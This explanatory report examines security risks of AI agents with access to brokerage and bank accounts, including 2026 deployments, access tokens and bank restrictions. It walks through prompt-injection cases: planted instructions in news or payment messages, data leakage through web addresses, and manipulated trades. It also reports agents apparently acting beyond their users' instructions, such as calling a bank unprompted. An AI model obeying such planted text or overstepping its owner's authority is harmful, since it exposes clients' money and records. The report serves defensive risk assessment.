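# Security of AI Agents with Access to Financial Data and Trading Systems

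## AI agents in finance and what attackers gain from them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, which it uses to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human approval. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions about a stock, an agent can look up the stock, check how many shares its user owns, and sell some of them. During 2026, several large brokers and banks gave agents this kind of access to customers' accounts and to the firms' own internal systems. These agents attract attackers because they read material written by strangers and can also spend someone's money.

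### One trade from start to finish

A broker is a firm that holds customers' investments and carries out their trades. Suppose a broker's customer owns 200 shares of a manufacturer, a holding that traders call a position. The customer has told an agent to read the news on their holdings every morning and to sell half the position in any company that cuts its profit forecast.

Each morning a supporting program sends the language model this instruction, along with a list of the tools it may use. A language model produces only text, so it acts by writing tool calls, which are requests to outside software, such as "search news" or "read positions". The model first asks for a news search, and the supporting program runs it and adds the articles it finds to the model's input. One article reports that the manufacturer has cut its forecast. The model then makes a second tool call, which shows that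 the account holds 200 of the manufacturer's shares, and a third, which returns the current price of $50. Next it writes a call to place an order, which is an instruction to the broker to buy or sell a stated quantity on stated terms. This order is to sell 100 shares at $49 or more each. The broker's software confirms that the account contains the shares and sends the order to an exchange or a trading firm. A buyer there takes the shares at $49.90, which fills the order, and the model writes its owner a two-line summary. All this can take less than a minute, and no person has read the article the sale was based on.

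Many of the new products send these requests through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, introduced it in late 2024. A broker can give agents access by running an MCP server, a program that offers tools that any agent built to the standard can use.

An investor can also profit from a fall in price. In short selling, the investor borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number back to return to the lender. Someone who sells 1,000 borrowed shares at $50 and buys them back at $45 keeps $5,000, less fees. If the price rises instead, the potential loss is unlimited. An attacker can therefore gain as much from sudden, heavy selling by someone else's agent as from heavy buying.

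### How an agent differs from an older trading algorithm

Software placed orders long before language models existed. A conventional trading algorithm follows steps that its programmers wrote. One common type splits a large purchase into hundreds of small orders and spreads them over the day. The inputs to these algorithms are mostly numbers, such as prices and volumes. Some firms also feed them news, but usually after other software has reduced each story to a score or a data field.

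Conventional algorithms can fail badly. In August 2012 a faulty software release at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. But an outsider could not have given Knight's software a different task just by writing to it. To exploit a conventional algorithm, an attacker generally has to shift the prices it takes in, which costs money, or tamper with its data or the machine it runs on.

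An agent reads free text such as news stories, emails, company filings and web pages, much of it written by people its owner has never met. The model receives both this material and the owner's instructions as text, so an attacker who hides instructions in a news story may get the model to follow them. The agent also chooses its own steps. Nobody programmed the agent in the example to read the positions before fetching a price, and on another morning it might consult a different website or skip a check. Owners want that flexibility, but it means a tester cannot list in advance everything the agent might do.

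Agents also differ from conventional algorithms in their permissions. A firm typically connects a conventional algorithm to particular markets for a particular job, whereas an agent can often do everything its owner can, especially when the owner has given it a password. According to ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026), JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon told the Economic Club of Chicago that a customer who wants an agent to make payments has to give it the code to the bank account and then assume that it will act properly.

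An agent's exposure to attack depends a good deal on what its owner asks it to do. On October 21, 2026, Interactive Brokers, a US-based online broker, announced a service through which a client's AI can submit orders without the client approving each one. One of the company's sample instructions is to trim, each morning, any position above 10% of the portfolio back to 8%. A conventional algorithm could do that from numbers alone, and the task gives an attacker little opportunity to interfere. Another sample instruction asks for a brief on what is driving the price whenever a position falls more than 7% from its 20-day high, which will probably require the AI to read what other people have published. A client can give both instructions to the same AI, so a program that can trade may also read text written by outsiders.

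Part of the appeal of agents is performance. In July 2026 JPMorgan compared eight of them with a conventional portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds and with the bank's own rules-based model of market conditions. The agents beat both in simulations covering roughly two decades, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026). The best agent returned 0.7 percentage points a year more than the 60/40 portfolio, according to InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (2026). However, a model trained on text from those decades may contain information about how the markets turned out. Historical simulations also have no adversary planting false stories, so they don't show how the agents would perform against one.

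### Deployment in 2026

Robinhood, a US broker used mainly by individual investors, opened to outside agents on May 27, 2026. Customers could connect an agent of their choice to the company's MCP servers and let it trade from a separate account they had funded for it. At first, agents could trade only stocks. Robinhood states in its disclosures that it does not control, supervise or monitor these agents, and that data a customer shares with an AI provider leaves the company's security environment (Robinhood, 2026).

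That first version suited technical users. In late September the company added an agent inside its own service, running on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and began offering it to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, 2026). Far fewer use agents; just over 150,000 had opened agentic accounts with the earlier tool. On October 27 the chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors that these accounts contained more than $250 million, according to a Chinese transcript of the call (金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026). That is about $1,700 per account, or less if the number of accounts had grown since September. In its operating data for October, Robinhood (2026) reported 28.9 million funded customers with $383 billion on the platform, so agents had access to less than 0.1% of the money.

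Roberts also reported that agents were transacting on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day, but that count probably includes requests for prices and account data. If every transaction were a trade, each agentic account would average about 200 a day, and the total would far exceed the 10.7 million daily trades at Charles Schwab, a broker with $13.33 trillion in client assets.

Schwab has moved more cautiously. In October it described a pilot in which traders connect a single AI model to its systems. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) reported that the model cannot move client funds and that Schwab blocks unauthorized agents that try to sign in as clients. By November 12 the pilot was open to a select group, who could use Claude to prepare and place trades with the client "in-the-loop" (Charles Schwab, *Schwab Announces Platform Enhancements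 Including MCP Server to Connect Clients' AI Platforms*). Interactive Brokers allows more, with a service that covers over 75,000 listed stocks, options and funds. The trading platforms eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect agents through MCP.

Banks use agents in their daily work more than the retail figures suggest. InvestmentNews cited a June KPMG survey in which 51% of banks were already piloting them. At UBS, agents gather information from meetings, accounts and emails, and can execute trades and money transfers once a human adviser approves the transaction. BNY gives its "digital employees" their own logins and a human manager. Morgan Stanley disclosed in early June that it was opening ShareWorks and Equity Edge, the platforms companies use to administer employee stock plans, to agents that those companies build. The unit that runs these platforms oversees about $1.2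 trillion and serves nearly half the companies in the S&P 500. The bank plans to extend agent access to all 3,400 of its stock-plan clients by 2027.

JPMorgan treats its own AI agents differently from outside agents. In June it planned to introduce agents later in the year that work for an hour or two without human intervention, compared with two or three minutes for earlier ones, according to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan's new AI agents can work for hours without human input* (2026). In November it completed a trial with the South Korean card company Hyundai Card in which the two firms' agents arranged simulated currency deals with each other, according to Singh's *JPMorgan, Hyundai Card test AI agents that can execute forex deals*. Yet the bank blocks outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them. On October 13, Dimon cited security risks as the reason, as Hong reported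 in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'* (2026). Some outside agents can still read balances through data-sharing firms such as Plaid, but they cannot send money or pay bills, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026).

### What an attacker can gain

The stakes are higher in finance because a successful attack can make money directly, without the attacker having to find a buyer for stolen goods. Executed orders are also hard to reverse because the counterparty usually traded in good faith and expects the trade to stand.

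Stealing client records requires the least access, because an agent that can only read data is enough. Fraudsters can use balances, holdings and tax numbers, and can impersonate the bank by calling a client and quoting last week's trades. Extortionists also want these records, and a foreign intelligence service might want to know who owes money to whom. An agent connected to a stock-plan platform could reveal what a company's executives own and when they can sell their shares. A bank can replace stolen account numbers and passwords, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a client's date of birth or net worth.

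Thieves who want cash will look for an agent that can send it. Many of the retail products described above block the simplest route by not letting agents withdraw money, so the exposure is greatest where a customer has given an agent a bank login or where a bank's own agents prepare payments. The chance of recovering stolen money depends on how it was sent. A cardholder can dispute a purchase, and a bank can sometimes recall a transfer if it acts before the thief empties the receiving account. With most cryptocurrencies, no institution can reverse a payment.

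Who bears the loss is less settled. US rules limit a consumer's liability for unauthorized electronic transfers, but they generally treat a transfer as authorized if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it and had not yet told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. It is unclear how this rule would apply to a hijacked agent, which carries out an attacker's instructions with its owner's authority. According to The Paypers, JPMorgan has warned customers that authorizing an outside agent may shift liability.

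Advance knowledge of trades appeals to a more patient attacker, one with capital to invest or a buyer for tips. If a fund's agent plans to buy a million shares at $20, and a purchase of this size usually lifts the price by 1%, someone who sees the plan can buy 100,000 shares first and sell them as the price rises. The attacker makes up to $20,000, and the fund pays more than it otherwise would have. The fund may never notice, because its agent does its job correctly. There is a market for such information. In 2015 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged 32 defendants over a scheme to trade on corporate press releases that hackers had stolen from newswire services before publication, and it put the profits at more than $100 million. A regulator can confiscate such gains years later, but the trades themselves are not reversed.

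An attacker can also profit by getting agents to move a price, even if withdrawals are banned. The attacker buys a stock, induces agents to buy it too, and sells at the higher price. With short selling, the attacker induces agents to sell and profits when the price falls. A cruder version needs only one victim. Suppose an option contract, which covers 100 shares, normally trades at 10 cents a share, and the attacker offers 50 contracts at $2 a share. An agent that accepts overpays by $9,500, and the account record shows an ordinary purchase.

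In the first half of 2025, thieves in Japan did something similar with stolen passwords. They broke into online brokerage accounts, sold the victims' holdings and bought thinly traded shares that they had apparently bought for themselves beforehand. Japan's Financial Services Agency counted more than 500 billion yen in unauthorized sales and purchases. Large brokers agreed to cover at least part of their customers' losses, but this did not reverse the trades.

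This scheme is more likely to work on a small company whose shares seldom trade than on a large one. All the money in Robinhood's agentic accounts in October came to less than 2% of the $14.8 billion in stocks that its customers traded on an average day, so those agents could hardly have moved a large company's share price for long. Exchanges can cancel trades made at absurd prices, but they do so sparingly. After Knight's malfunction produced trades in more than 150 stocks, the New York Stock Exchange canceled trades in only six.

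Attackers may want to disrupt a firm's agents even when they don't stand to profit. An extortionist might stop the agents and demand payment, a hostile state might want customers to lose confidence in a bank, and a short seller of the bank's shares would gain from either attack. An attacker can disrupt an agent without damaging the system by inducing it to cancel its own orders or repeat a useless task until its computing budget runs out. Engineers can usually restart the system within hours, but they cannot recover the trades the agent should have made in the meantime. For a firm that relied on the agent to sell in a falling market, those missed trades may be the largest loss.

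## Listing what an agent can reach and how much it could lose

Anyone securing an agent, or judging whether someone else has secured it, first needs a list of its authority, meaning everything it is technically able to read or do, regardless of its instructions. Instructing an agent to "never email anyone outside the firm" does not reduce its authority if it still has an email tool, because an attacker who hijacks the agent can use that tool. The owner can use the list to estimate how much an attacker could take.

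### Making the list

The list covers every source the agent reads, every record it can see, every action it can take and every channel through which data can leave. The running system's settings are a better guide than the design document. MCP lets a connected program retrieve a server's current list of tools, the firm's access controls show which files a login can open, and its network rules show which outside addresses the agent can contact.

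The name of a tool can understate what it does. The European Financial Services Round Table (EFR), which draws on security staff at large banks and insurers, gives an example in *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026). An attacker manipulates a customer-service agent that has a "refund tool" into sending a large sum to an outside account. The list should describe a refund tool as a payment tool if it accepts any account number.

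The next step is to mark whatever an outsider can influence. The table does this for a hypothetical wealth management firm with 4,000 clients.

| | What the agent has | What an outsider can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Sources it reads | Client emails, news sites, company filings, a paid price feed, its own saved notes | Emails, news and filings directly; notes, if the agent copies outside text into them; prices, by trading |
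| Records it can see | Clients' holdings, tax numbers and transaction histories; the firm's planned trades | Any field that holds text from outside, such as a payment message |
| Actions it can take | Place and cancel orders, prepare transfers, edit client files | The price offered on the other side of a trade; payee details that arrive by email |
| Channels out | Email, web requests, the AI provider's servers | Any email or web address that an outsider supplies |

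People tend to trust internal records too much. Someone who sends a client $1 can often attach a message, and the bank stores that message in the client's transaction history. An agent that reads the history will read text written by a stranger, even though the text comes from the bank's own database.

For each action, the list should also record whether a person approves it. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts financial agents into four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the agent only advises and people take every action. At the highest, it runs a portfolio and people set only broad goals and constraints. These levels are useful for judging transactions but much less useful for judging the risk to data, because an agent that only advises can still leak every client file it can read if it can browse the web.

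Finally, for each marked source, the assessor assumes that the model will follow any instructions an outsider writes there, and lists every action and channel available to the agent in the same run. This assumption is pessimistic because models ignore many such instructions, but the list is meant to show what could be lost when a model follows one.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers faced a version of this problem decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers could run the company's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a protected directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing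 records. One customer chose the billing file for the debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. Tymshare's compiler had some authority from the company and some from the customer, and it could not specify which it was using when it opened a file. Hardy considered having the compiler refuse certain file names, but each new rule either created a security hole or broke a legitimate program. The billing file was not the only sensitive file in the directory, and some users might have had good reason to write there.

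Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer without access to the billing records could not give the compiler a capability for them.

When a stranger emails an agent to ask for a client's holdings, the agent is in the compiler's position, because it can open a file that the stranger cannot. Hardy's solution helps to some extent, because a firm can start each run with access to only one client's file. It is harder to apply within a run. The compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so engineers could attach a different permission to each. A language model does not separate the owner's instructions from the stranger's email in this way, so there is no obvious place to attach the permissions.

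Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the same comparison in December 2025. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* suggested treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", because the technology does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. The NCSC advised developers to reduce the risk and impact of an attack instead of hoping for a complete fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. It added that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

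### Private data, outside text and a way to send data out

Some entries on the list are much more dangerous in combination than separately. The programmer Simon Willison warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads content the attacker could have written, and can send information out. He had earlier coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit the mixing of trusted and untrusted text.

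Some of the ways an agent can leak data are easier to miss than an email tool. An agent that can only fetch web pages can still include a client's balance in the address it requests, and whoever runs the website can read it. Image addresses can leak data in the same way when the agent loads the image, and so can links that the agent gives its user to click.

One of Willison's examples was a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The connector could read public problem reports, which anyone can file, as well as private code, and it could publish proposed changes. A hostile report could therefore lead an agent to copy the private code into public view. This single connector supplied the whole combination, but Willison worried more that MCP encourages people to assemble it themselves from different companies' tools. Vendors had usually fixed such flaws in their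 own products by blocking the route by which data could leave, but no vendor can do that for a user who connects its product to another company's.

Willison also distrusted filtering products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. At that rate, an attacker who sends 100 differently worded emails can expect about five to get through.

The warning is about stolen data, but a trading agent can lose money without leaking anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the warning to cover actions. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. JPMorganChase uses a similar test in *Securing the next generation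 of AI agents* (2026), which calls for continuous enforcement and oversight where an agent processes untrusted inputs, has access to sensitive data and can act externally. The bank accepts lighter controls for agents that are read-only and confined.

Willison criticized Meta's rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), arguing that an agent that takes untrustworthy input and can change things can do harm even without access to private data. For example, an agent trading from a new account that contains only cash has little to leak, but a false news story can still get it to waste the cash. An assessor can close this gap by counting any account with money in it as a sensitive system. Nearly every agent that trades on the news then has all three properties and needs supervision.

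An owner can sometimes split the work between sessions instead. For example, Interactive Brokers' sample instructions include trimming oversized positions, which requires no outside text, and explaining a fall in price, which requires no power to trade. If the software allows it, the owner could run the first in a trading session without web access and the second in a research session without an order tool. The research session would still combine account data with outside text, so its web requests would need restrictions. Meta suggests letting an agent open only addresses that trusted sources returned, not ones it composed itself. The separation fails if the trading session reads notes that the research session saved.

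### What a Robinhood agent can read and trade

According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an outside agent that a customer connects can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances, positions, transactions and order history, but it can place trades only in the dedicated agentic account. In June 2026, Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten tools. Eight looked up information or simulated an order, and the other two placed and canceled orders. None could send money or a message.

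If a customer keeps $400,000 in an ordinary Robinhood account and $2,000 in the agentic one, a hijacked agent could spend the $2,000 on worthless shares but could not sell anything in the larger account. The customer's trading loss is at most $2,000, provided that the agentic account cannot borrow and cannot hold anything that can lose more than it cost. In June, the second condition was easy to check because agents could only buy stocks and sell the ones they held.

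Agents can now trade options and cryptocurrency as well. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* warns that certain complex options strategies, including "multi-leg" ones that combine several contracts, can lose more than the original investment. The comparison site Finder says agents cannot place multi-leg orders, so the $2,000 bound still looks sound, but it depends on product rules that Robinhood could change.

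No similar limit protects the data. The same agent can read the $400,000 account's number, everything in it and every past order. Robinhood's own tools could not send this information to an attacker, but the agent runs in a program such as Claude or ChatGPT, which the customer may also have connected to email and the web. Robinhood's sample requests include asking the agent to consult news and "social sentiment". A customer who follows that suggestion may well give the agent the combination of capabilities Willison warned about, through tools that Robinhood does not control. Cutting the deposit from $2,000 to $200 would reduce the possible trading loss by 90% but leave the same data exposed.

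Robinhood limits agents' access more tightly in a related product, its Agentic Credit Card. The company said at the launch that an agent using the product can by default reach only one virtual card, not the customer's main card number or any other account information. A trading agent needs to see more than that to advise a customer on their whole portfolio. But a customer who only wants it to buy $100 of a stock after each 2% fall is exposing years of records for no benefit.

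### A bound on trading losses

A dedicated account limits the loss to what is in it. That is little comfort to a firm whose agent trades for thousands of clients, so the firm also needs to know how much the agent could lose before someone stops it. A simple bound is

L = min(C, s × r × t) × d

where L is the loss, C is the cap on the total value the agent may trade, s is the size of the largest order it can place, r is the number of orders it can place per minute, t is the number of minutes until someone or something stops it, and d is the fraction lost per dollar traded. The product s × r × t is the most the agent could trade in the time available. The cap matters only if it is smaller than that.

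Suppose the hypothetical wealth manager's agent can place ten orders a minute of up to $2 million each, with no cap on total trading, and the firm needs 15 minutes to notice an attack and stop it. The agent could then trade $2 million × 10 × 15 = $300 million. If it loses 1% of that amount, the firm or its clients lose $3 million. Limits that ordinary software enforces could reduce this loss considerably.

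The agent does not need $300 million in cash to do this, because it can buy and sell the same shares repeatedly and lose a little each time. Robinhood's agentic accounts had generated more than $1.6 billion in trades by September, according to Finder. That is roughly six times the money they held in late October.

The values of s and r should be the highest the system will accept. If the agent's usual order is $50,000 but the software would pass one for $2 million, then s is $2 million. If 20 copies of the agent can trade at once, r must include orders from all of them. The time t runs until the last bad order, so it includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and canceling orders that are still open. In this example each minute costs $200,000, so an attack that went unnoticed for an hour would cost $12 million. Knight Capital's faulty software lost about $10 million a minute.

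The fraction d is the hardest to estimate. It must include the gap between buying and selling prices, the effect of the agent's own orders on the price, and any further loss before the firm sells what the agent bought. For shares in large companies, 1% may be reasonable, but a hijacked agent trades what the attacker chooses, possibly with the attacker on the other side. If it pays $2 for options worth 10 cents, d is 95%, and two orders of $2 million lose $3.8 million within seconds, more than the agent would lose in 15 minutes at 1%.

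L is a true bound only if d is the worst case among all the investments the agent can trade. If d is an average, L is only an estimate. For this firm, restricting the agent to heavily traded shares would probably reduce the possible loss far more than halving its response time.

### Transfers and stolen records

Transfers to new payees need their own bound because the whole amount is lost unless the bank can recover it. The bound is the total the agent could send to new payees before the firm stops it, or the money available if that is less. If the wealth manager's agent could send $100,000 at a time and made five transfers before the firm stopped it, the loss would be $500,000. Including these transfers in the trading total and applying the 1% rate would add only $5,000 to the estimated loss.

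A firm that forbids an agent from adding payees should also check whether the agent can edit existing ones, since changing a payee's account number has the same effect. EFR proposes using software outside the model to block any refund that changes the recipient's account number or exceeds a preapproved amount.

A firm can state the most it could lose in stolen records as the number of clients and the kinds of record exposed. For the wealth manager, whose agent can reach every client's files, that might be "4,000 clients, with tax numbers and holdings". A dollar figure would depend on what the thieves did with the records, which the firm cannot know in advance. If the agent can open only 20 files a minute, an attacker gets 300 of them in 15 minutes. If a single search returns every client, the attacker gets all 4,000 almost at once, and a faster response hardly helps.

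### How the list goes wrong

An agent that works through an employee's login can open everything the employee can. A wealth adviser may look after 150 clients but have access to all 4,000 files to cover for colleagues. The adviser has little reason to browse the other 3,850 and could be fired for it, but neither of these restrains a hijacked agent. McKerchar notes in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that the agent follows the attacker's instructions with the user's privileges, and that the user never sees the attack.

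Excess access can also cause trouble without an attacker. EFR describes an insurance agent that tries to "improve reasoning" by looking up medical records unrelated to the claim it is handling. A list based on the agent's job description would omit those records. EFR recommends giving each agent its own identity, with permissions specific to its purpose.

A forgotten connector can also make a new permission riskier than it looks. Suppose an analyst links an agent to a shared drive for a test and never removes the link. Six months later, a colleague asks to let the same agent browse the web. The reviewer sees a harmless request to read public pages, but approving it would leave the agent with access to private files, exposure to outside text and a way to send data out. EFR advises firms to keep a complete inventory of each agent's components, including tools, plugins, memory stores and MCP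 settings. Giving every connector a named owner and an expiry date would make forgotten ones easier to find.

Even an accurate list goes out of date when a supplier adds tools. Robinhood said in June that it would add more tools to the ten then available. The Information reported that by July Robinhood had added options trading and was giving agents more kinds of data, including tax lots, which record what a customer paid for particular shares. Robinhood later added cryptocurrency trading. A customer who wrote "can only trade stocks" in June would have had an inaccurate list within weeks, without having changed anything.

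EFR calls the general problem "drift", meaning that an agent's effective autonomy grows beyond what the firm approved. A firm can catch much of it automatically by comparing the tools a server offers with the approved list each time the agent starts, and keeping anything new switched off until someone reviews it. The comparison should include each tool's inputs as well as its name, because a supplier can extend an existing order tool from stocks to options without adding a new tool.

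## Passwords, tokens and the identity of agents

An agent's authority over an account depends largely on how the customer grants it access. If the customer types a bank password into the agent's settings, the agent can do everything the customer can do online. The customer can grant much less authority by approving a connection on the bank's own website. The bank then issues an access token, a revocable digital credential that lets software use the account with stated permissions and without the password. In October 2026, large US banks began publicly blocking agents that tried to log in with passwords.

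### Three ways into an account

| | What a thief obtains | How to cut off access | Whether the bank can tell agent from human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's password | Everything the customer can see and do online | Change the password, end open sessions and remove trusted devices | Only by inference from behavior |
| Read-only token | The records the token covers | Cancel the token | Yes, though it may not know which agent |
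| Token for named transactions | The power to make those transactions, up to any limits | Cancel the token | Yes, though it may not know which agent |

An agent that logs in with a customer's password has no limits of its own and no separate audit trail, as National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* points out. Many banks send a one-time code when someone logs in from a new device, but a customer who wants the agent to work will pass the code on to it. Changing the password later also disconnects any other service that relies on it.

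A thief with a read-only token cannot send money but can still collect the records that fraudsters and extortionists want. Canceling the token stops further reading but does not delete existing copies. In *Agentic AI & Open Finance* (2026), the Financial Data Exchange (FDX), an industry standards body with about 200 member organizations, says that copies may end up in conversation logs, transaction databases and an agent's long-term memory, and that some companies may use the data to train models.

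The danger of a stolen transaction token depends on how narrowly the bank defines the transactions it allows. A thief can take $200 a month with a token that allows payments of up to that amount to anyone, but can do little except pay the customer's bill if the token only allows payments to the customer's electricity company. British banks already support capped recurring payments to a payee the customer has approved. According to FDX, most North American banks have not built ways for outside software to make transactions, apart from special arrangements with particular partners.

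A hijacked agent already holds a valid token, so an attacker does not need to steal one. Limits on the token still apply, and they restrict what the attacker can do through the agent.

### How a bank issues a token

Most access tokens come from OAuth, an open standard for giving one company's software limited access to an account at another company. Suppose a customer wants a budgeting agent to read a checking account. The agent's developer has already registered with the bank. Its app sends the customer's browser to the bank's website with a list of the permissions it requests, called scopes. The customer logs in there, so the app never receives the password, and chooses which accounts to share.

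The bank then sends the browser back to the app with a code that works once and expires within minutes. The app's server sends the code to the bank, along with proof that the server belongs to the registered company, and receives an access token in exchange. This step keeps the token out of the browser, where other software might copy it. The app attaches the token to every later request, and the bank's software checks that the token is still valid and covers the data requested.

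Access tokens often expire within an hour. So that the customer doesn't have to log in again each time, the bank may also issue a refresh token, which the app can exchange for new access tokens until someone cancels it. Refresh tokens are therefore more valuable to steal, and a supplier that stores them for thousands of customers is an attractive target.

FDX publishes a common format for account and transaction data, which OAuth does not specify, so an app can request the same data in the same way from different banks. The format can be combined with FAPI, a stricter version of OAuth that ties a token to a secret key held by the registered app, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

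Many agents connect to banks through intermediaries. Meta's Muse, a personal assistant launched in September 2026, uses data-sharing services such as Plaid. According to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026), customers either give Plaid their bank login or approve its access through the bank's portal. The same agent may therefore depend on a shared password at one bank and a token at another. Even with a token, the bank may know only that the request comes from Plaid or a particular app, not which agent will use the data.

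FDX's members disagree about whether that is a problem. Some think existing contracts and registration rules already make the companies that operate agents accountable. Others want each request to identify the agent or its operator, so that a bank can trace a harmful action. The second group's argument is stronger when one company runs many agents, because a bank that cannot tell them apart may have to disconnect all of them to stop one.

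Agents also complicate how customers give permission. Scopes are often coarse, and an app that once did one job may now have a broad assignment that changes from day to day. FDX raises the possibility that a customer will let the agent complete the permission screens itself. A hijacked agent could then approve its own request for more authority. A bank can prevent this by requiring the customer to approve any such request on a device the agent cannot operate.

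### The October 2026 restrictions

Muse can browse websites, fill out forms and make purchases, and its arrival made the security of such agents an urgent concern for banks. By September 24, a coalition of global banks was warning that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

On October 13, JPMorgan confirmed its block on outside agents, and a spokeswoman said the bank does not let third parties obtain customers' credentials and log in for them "because it is not safe", according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. The bank had long opposed screen scraping, in which software logs in as the customer and copies data from the web pages. Its chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, repeated that objection on an earnings call the same day, according to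 NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan's AI Restrictions Explained*.

Other institutions set out their positions within days. Bank of America said on October 14 that it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who is liable for payments that agents authorize, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*. The bank wants a person to approve money leaving an account. On October 16 Citigroup said it does not let outside agents log in or make transactions on its digital platforms, and Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said his firm was blocking them too. By contrast, Wells Fargo's new terms, effective November 24, let customers use agents at their own risk and let the bank cut an agent off at any time.

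On October 22, Axios published the fullest account of what banks had been seeing, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), which was based on unnamed sources. Mills reported that major US banks were detecting unauthorized third-party agents inside customer accounts. Customers had generally given the agents their logins and permission to enter, which most banks' rules forbid. Some banks had also tracked agents that contacted call centers or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Mills gave no count of agents or accounts. She reported that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents and that these concerns had led several banks to impose restrictions, most of which were already public.

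No bank reported a theft of customer funds. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills said the agents were not hacking or draining accounts and were largely following their users' instructions. One exception was an agent that called a bank to complain without first consulting the account holder. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, drawing on Reuters reporting, also found no confirmed losses. Morgan Stanley told Axios it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", but this does not establish whether customers had given their own agents access.

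Reports of agents exceeding their instructions are hard to assess because a bank can see what an agent does in an account but not what the customer told it to do. An agent that calls to dispute a fee may be acting on its own initiative, or the customer may have told it to "sort out my bank charges".

It is also unclear how many agents got past the banks. A banking industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' logins. Schwab's Wurster receives a daily report on blocked agents and said there were "not many", according to Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report claims unvetted AI agents*. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* quotes him putting the weekly number in the "tens and twenties". These figures leave out any agent that Schwab's systems mistook for a client, so they don't show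 how many got through. A bank executive told Axios that it was hard to tell agents apart, or to know whether a customer had authorized one. In Digital Transactions (2026), a commentator whose company works with banks said that banks "cannot reliably distinguish" a customer from the customer's agent.

Banks have long looked for automated logins by checking the device, its location and the rhythm of typing. These clues may expose an agent running in a distant data center, but they are weaker when the agent works in a browser on the customer's computer. Fraud models trained on human behavior can therefore block a legitimate agent or admit a malicious one. Meta has said it is developing a protocol called Poppy that would let a personal agent signal that it is acting for a customer. This would help banks recognize cooperative agents, but thieves have no reason to make their software identify itself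 as an agent.

### Whether customers should be able to let agents in

Banks that block agents have a strong security case against password logins, but they also have a commercial reason to keep agents away from deposits. In an estimate described by The Paypers, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo warned that agents could move idle cash from checking accounts, which pay 0.1% on average, to accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

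A customer with $10,000 in checking would earn about $390 more a year by moving it from an account that pays 0.1% interest to one that pays 4%. Customers can still make the transfer themselves despite the block on agents, but many never get around to it. JPMorgan's long opposition to screen scraping suggests that its security concern is more than a pretext. But a bank could issue a token that allows transfers only to a savings account in the customer's own name. A thief would gain little from stealing such a token, so security would be a weaker reason for refusing to offer one.

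Schwab restricts what agents can do more than what they can see. Its pilot, described earlier, lets Claude place trades with the client involved but not move client funds. This prevents the simplest kind of theft, but private records and trading are still exposed. It is also less convenient than full access, because an agent that finds a better savings rate has to leave the transfer to its owner.

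Others want customers to decide what an agent may do. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued that most of the activity Axios described came from agents that users had authorized and was "in no way cyberattacks". He said banks should support such agents but could restrict them to read-only access, and urged caution about giving them full power to act through a customer's login. Robinhood already has separate agentic accounts with limits and a kill switch, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Some of the proposals FDX gathered would limit an agent's powers by purpose and time.

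This approach offers the most convenience and the most competition, but it depends on customers choosing sensible limits, banks enforcing them, and revocation working in practice. National Law Review suggests that bank staff record the agent's name and provider when a customer withdraws permission, and that banks be able to change credentials and reset registered devices on request. A bank can offer all this and still block password logins, and customers would have less reason to share a password if a limited token gave the agent the access it needed.

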